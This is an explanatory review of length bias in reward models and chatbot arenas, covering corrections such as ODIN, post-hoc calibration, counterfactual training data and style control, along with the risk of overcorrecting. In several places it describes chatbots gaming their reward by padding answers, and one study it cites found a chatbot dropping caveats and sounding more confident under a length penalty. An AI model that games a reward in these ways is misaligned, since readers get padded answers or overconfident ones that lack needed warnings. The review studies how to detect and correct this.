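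An instruction to ignore length might not be enough. Wu and Aji's raters judged longer answers more accurate even when asked only about accuracy, and raters who stop reading partway through an answer won't notice padding at the end. A trial could test this by giving the instruction to a random half of the raters. If raters without it picked the longer answer 60 per cent of the time, detecting a fall to 55 per cent would take about 1,500 independent votes in each group. Some of the longer answers would have to contain useful additions, such as a warning to turn off the circuit breaker, because raters who try to ignore length might give these too little credit.

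### Penalties and balanced data

The simplest correction in training is to subtract a fixed amount from an answer's reward for each word or character it contains. With a penalty of 0.001 per character, for example, an answer loses one point more than an answer 1,000 characters shorter. One point is a heavy penalty if a reward model's scores mostly differ by less than a point but trivial if they differ by ten, so developers have to choose a new value for each reward model.

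They can also balance the training data, so that the longer answer wins in about half of the pairs. Singhal and colleagues tried both approaches in 2023. According to *ODIN*, their changes to reinforcement learning lowered the reward and did not stop answers from growing longer than the starting model's. Their changes to the reward model either made it less accurate or left much of its correlation with length in place.

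### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together. The main model had seven billion parameters. The second was less than a tenth of that size, had a higher learning rate and received text with random noise added. The researchers expected the second model to pick up simple patterns such as length, because it lacked the capacity and the clean input to learn much else.

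During training, Shen and colleagues multiplied the two models' outputs and adjusted both models so that the product predicted raters' choices. This reduces the pressure on the main model to learn about length. In a simplified example, the small model gives odds of three to one in favour of the longer answer. If raters chose that answer, the combined prediction already favours it by three to one when the main model has no preference. If raters chose the shorter answer, the main model must favour it by more than three to one, based on something other than length, for the combined prediction to favour it too. After training, the researchers discarded the small model and used only the main one to train the chatbot.

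Shen and colleagues tested their correction on Anthropic's public dataset of human choices. The average answer from their Alpaca chatbot grew from 513 to 689 (apparently characters) with an ordinary reward model, but only to 586 with the corrected one, so the correction prevented nearly three-fifths of the growth. People preferred the corrected chatbot to the ordinary one 57.5 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. This is some evidence that the shorter answers were no worse, though people judged only a limited number of them.

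The reward still depended on length. Its rank correlation with length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 in one of Shen and colleagues' reward models, but only from 0.18 to 0.14 in the Alpaca one. They accept that the method may not eliminate the bias. The method also doesn't require the small model to learn about length in particular. If the small model picked up some other simple feature that raters were right to value, the main model would be less likely to learn it.

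*ODIN* makes the separation explicit. One reward model produces two scores for each answer, Q for quality and L for length, and training adjusts their sum to predict raters' choices. An additional penalty pushes the two scores apart:

penalty = |correlation(Q, length)| − correlation(L, length)

The penalty reaches its minimum of −1 when Q has no correlation with length and L correlates perfectly with it. Another term keeps the two scores from relying on the same internal features. After this training, the developers discard L and use Q alone to train the chatbot.

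In a test on human choices from the OpenAssistant dataset, Q's correlation with length was −0.03. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent because two larger changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

| Pairs in the test | Ordinary reward model | *ODIN* |
|---|---|---|
| Raters chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Raters chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

Raters chose the longer answer in 66 per cent of the test pairs. The figures imply that the ordinary reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 78 per cent of pairs and the corrected model did so in about 73 per cent, still more often than raters chose it. A score can be uncorrelated with length across a whole dataset and still usually be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt, because prompts differ in how long their answers tend to be.

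Chen, Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the method improved a chatbot's answers or merely shortened them. They compared pairs of chatbots whose answers had similar average lengths, one trained with *ODIN* and the other with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. At all three lengths they tried, the students preferred the *ODIN* chatbot more often than the other. Because the lengths were similar, a preference for longer or shorter answers is unlikely to explain the result, so this is better evidence of quality than a lower correlation. But each comparison used only 60 prompts, and the chatbots were small models from 2023.

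### Subtracting length from finished scores

A developer who cannot retrain a reward model can adjust the scores it produces. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* by estimating the average reward at each length and subtracting it. If answers of about 500 characters average 2.0 points and answers of about 1,500 characters average 3.0, a short answer that scored 2.5 ends up with 0.5, and a long one that scored 3.2 ends up with 0.2. The short answer now ranks higher because it beat the average for its length by more.

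The estimates of these averages come from a curve fitted to the rewards and lengths of many answers. Each point on the curve gives the most weight to answers of similar length. The calculation needs no new human choices and took 30 seconds for 300,000 answers.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues tested their correction on 33 reward models. The average correlation between reward and length, ignoring its direction, fell from 0.293 to 0.023. When they applied a fixed penalty first and then their own correction, RewardBench scores rose by 3.11 points on average, though four of the models did slightly worse. The researchers also trained chatbots on preferences derived from the corrected scores. Compared with training on uncorrected scores, this raised win rates on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval by about 9.5 percentage points for a Llama model and about 7 for a Gemma model. The chatbots' scores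 on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning also fell less. With uncorrected scores, one Gemma model's average on those tests had fallen from 63.7 to 55.3.

These results show that the correction can help, but the AlpacaEval result depends on an LLM judge and on a win rate already adjusted for an estimated effect of length. The method also assumes that the true difference in quality between two answers does not, on average, depend on their lengths. If longer answers tend to be better because they contain more useful information, the curve will include part of that advantage in the estimated bias.

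### Later corrections

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to train reward models not to favour an answer just because it is longer. They started with pairs from the models' training data in which neither answer was unusually long. They had GPT-4o lengthen the losing answer, then trained the models to prefer the original winner to the lengthened answer. They did the same for jargon, vagueness, flattery and list formatting, and mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

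The table shows how often the reward models disagreed with the majority of raters on the edited test pairs, relative to before.

| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

On average, disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and RewardBench scores barely changed. The improvement for length amounts to only about three of the roughly 100 test pairs, so it could be due to chance. The training pairs may have been too easy, because raters had already rejected the answer that GPT-4o lengthened. A reward model could often pick the winner by its content without learning anything new about length.

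Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for flattery and lists to overcorrection. The reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did, so training them to favour lists less made them worse. The same could happen with length in a reward model that doesn't favour it more than people do. According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), a framework called Crome uses edited answers to teach a reward model to distinguish real improvements from superficial changes of style. In principle, training on both kinds of edit should protect better against overcorrection than training on padding alone.

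Other recent work still adjusts scores or the training objective. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) intervenes when a reward model scores an answer, and targets paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks as well as length. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that a length penalty and a length term added to the training objective shortened a chatbot's answers only to a limited extent over repeated rounds of training. Its own method, designed to keep the features people prefer from drifting between rounds, shortened answers more.

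A correction can also shorten answers and make them worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small Llama chatbot with a penalty of zero, four or eight points per 100 tokens, repeating each experiment four times. The penalties shortened the answers, but the chatbot also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, although its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, training left both confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused these changes. One possible reason is that the chatbot left out caveats to keep its answers short.

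The correlation between reward and length on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed this problem. After a correction, the chatbot learns to write new answers that score well under the new reward, and those may differ from the answers researchers used to test the correction. The paper proves that no score on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the chatbot to another bias or removes too much, even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer in the set. It surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to establish success.

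### Style control against outside tests

Style control adjusts a ranking after people have voted, by adding differences in style to the Bradley-Terry fit. To test whether this makes the ranking more accurate, researchers need a standard that does not come from the same votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven tests of chatbots' abilities. The first was the raw ranking, the second adjusted for formatting, and the third also adjusted for length, vocabulary, readability and sentence structure. The table shows each version's rank correlation with the tests.

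| Outside test | Chatbots compared | Raw | Formatting control | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

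Formatting control lowered the correlation with all seven tests, but every 95 per cent interval for the change included zero. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the interval ran from −0.079 to +0.054. For FrontierMath, it ended exactly at zero. The seven results are not independent, because the same rankings and many of the same chatbots appear in several of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent results, which would all be in the same direction less than 2 per cent of the time if formatting control made no difference.

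Full control is more relevant to length. It lowered the correlation with six of the seven tests. For the Epoch index, the correlation fell by 0.081, with an interval for the change from −0.199 to +0.005. The intervals for the other declines also include zero. Even if the decline is real, length may not be the cause, because full control also removes differences in vocabulary and sentence structure.

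In all four comparisons with LMArena's rankings, which come from human votes, formatting control slightly raised the correlation and full control lowered it. Only one of these eight changes was clearly different from zero, a fall of 0.082 under full control. Agreement with another arena can't validate a correction, since voters in both arenas may share the same biases. The ability tests are also an imperfect check, because they measure skills such as mathematics and programming, whereas many visitors want an explanation or help with writing. A ranking could therefore serve visitors better and still match the tests less well.

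The Epoch comparison does not cover some of the largest changes in rank. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Neither chatbot is among the 38 that Zilinskas and colleagues could match with the index, so the comparison cannot confirm that the new order is an improvement, although many people would expect a newer, more capable model to rank higher.

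Zilinskas and colleagues advise arenas to publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. In their analysis, full control moved 36 of 116 chatbots by at least ten places, and readers who see only one ranking would not know how much a chatbot's place depends on the adjustment. The gap between the rankings does not show which is right. They also want arenas to state what each adjustment removes, and to present it as a choice rather than as a way to recover the correct order.

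### When removing length removes content

The main objection to correcting for length is that useful information makes answers longer. An adjustment that counts length against an answer may penalise the light-switch answer that mentions the circuit breaker as well as the one that repeats itself. Zilinskas and colleagues raise this problem for rankings, and it applies equally to reward models.

The earlier example of how training lengthens answers also shows how a correction can remove too much. Usefulness u and length z, both in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.2, and the 0.08 is raters' bias towards length itself:

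reward = 0.5u + 0.08z

Because longer answers are also somewhat more useful, the average reward rises with length by 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.18. A method that subtracts the average reward at each length will therefore subtract 0.18z, which leaves:

corrected reward = 0.5u − 0.10z

The raters' bias accounts for only 0.08 of the 0.18, and the other 0.10 reflected useful content. The corrected reward is higher for the shorter of two equally useful answers, by slightly more than raters had favoured the longer one. It would still pass a test that measured only the correlation between reward and length, because that correlation is now zero.

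The loss appears small on average. *ODIN* lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and Huang, Qiu and colleagues' correction raised the average RewardBench score. But averages can obscure the kind of error that the objection predicts. *ODIN*'s error rate rose from 13.2 to 17.6 per cent on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* cites a 2025 observation that techniques for separating out length bias often overcorrect, which makes the reward models perform poorly in use.

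Another reply is that a correction need not remove the whole association. Huang, Qiu and colleagues show that a developer can weaken the correction by multiplying the subtracted amount by a constant. In the example above, subtracting 44 per cent of the estimated effect would remove the bias of 0.08 and leave the rest. But it is hard to know that 44 per cent is the right figure, because a regression on the raters' choices gives only the total of 0.18.

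Defenders of length control could also argue that overcorrection is the lesser risk. Training can turn a slight preference for length into much longer answers, so a developer might accept a chatbot that is occasionally too brief. That is reasonable when readers can easily ask for more, but less so when the answer omits a safety warning, because a reader who doesn't know about the danger has no reason to ask.

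### What a correction would have to show

Researchers could meet the objection by testing corrected reward models on both kinds of pair that Soumik built for LLM judges. A reward model should not score the longer answer higher when the extra words are padding, but it should when they contain something the reader needs. Bharadwaj and colleagues designed their test pairs for length to differ only in padding, so a reward model could do well on them by giving all long answers low scores.

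Mathematics makes it easier to build such pairs, because a correct solution can be short or long. *One Bias After Another* uses questions with a known answer and has a model lengthen the correct solution, up to an average of 477 words. It aims to remove only the differences in reward that come from length when correctness is the same, so that a reward model doesn't prefer a wrong answer for its length. Everyday questions often have no single correct answer, so people would have to decide which details a reader needs before seeing the reward model's scores.

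Researchers also need to examine what a chatbot writes after training with the correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing with at least two different starting chatbots, either by training them or by picking the best of many answers, and reporting changes in length, expressed confidence and flattery alongside correctness. If answers become shorter while correctness stays steady and other biases do not grow, the correction has probably removed padding.

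People should judge some of those answers too, but their votes alone cannot settle the question if they have a verbosity bias. Chen, Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing chatbots whose answers had similar average lengths. A stronger test would be whether people can use the answers to complete the task, such as replacing a light switch safely.
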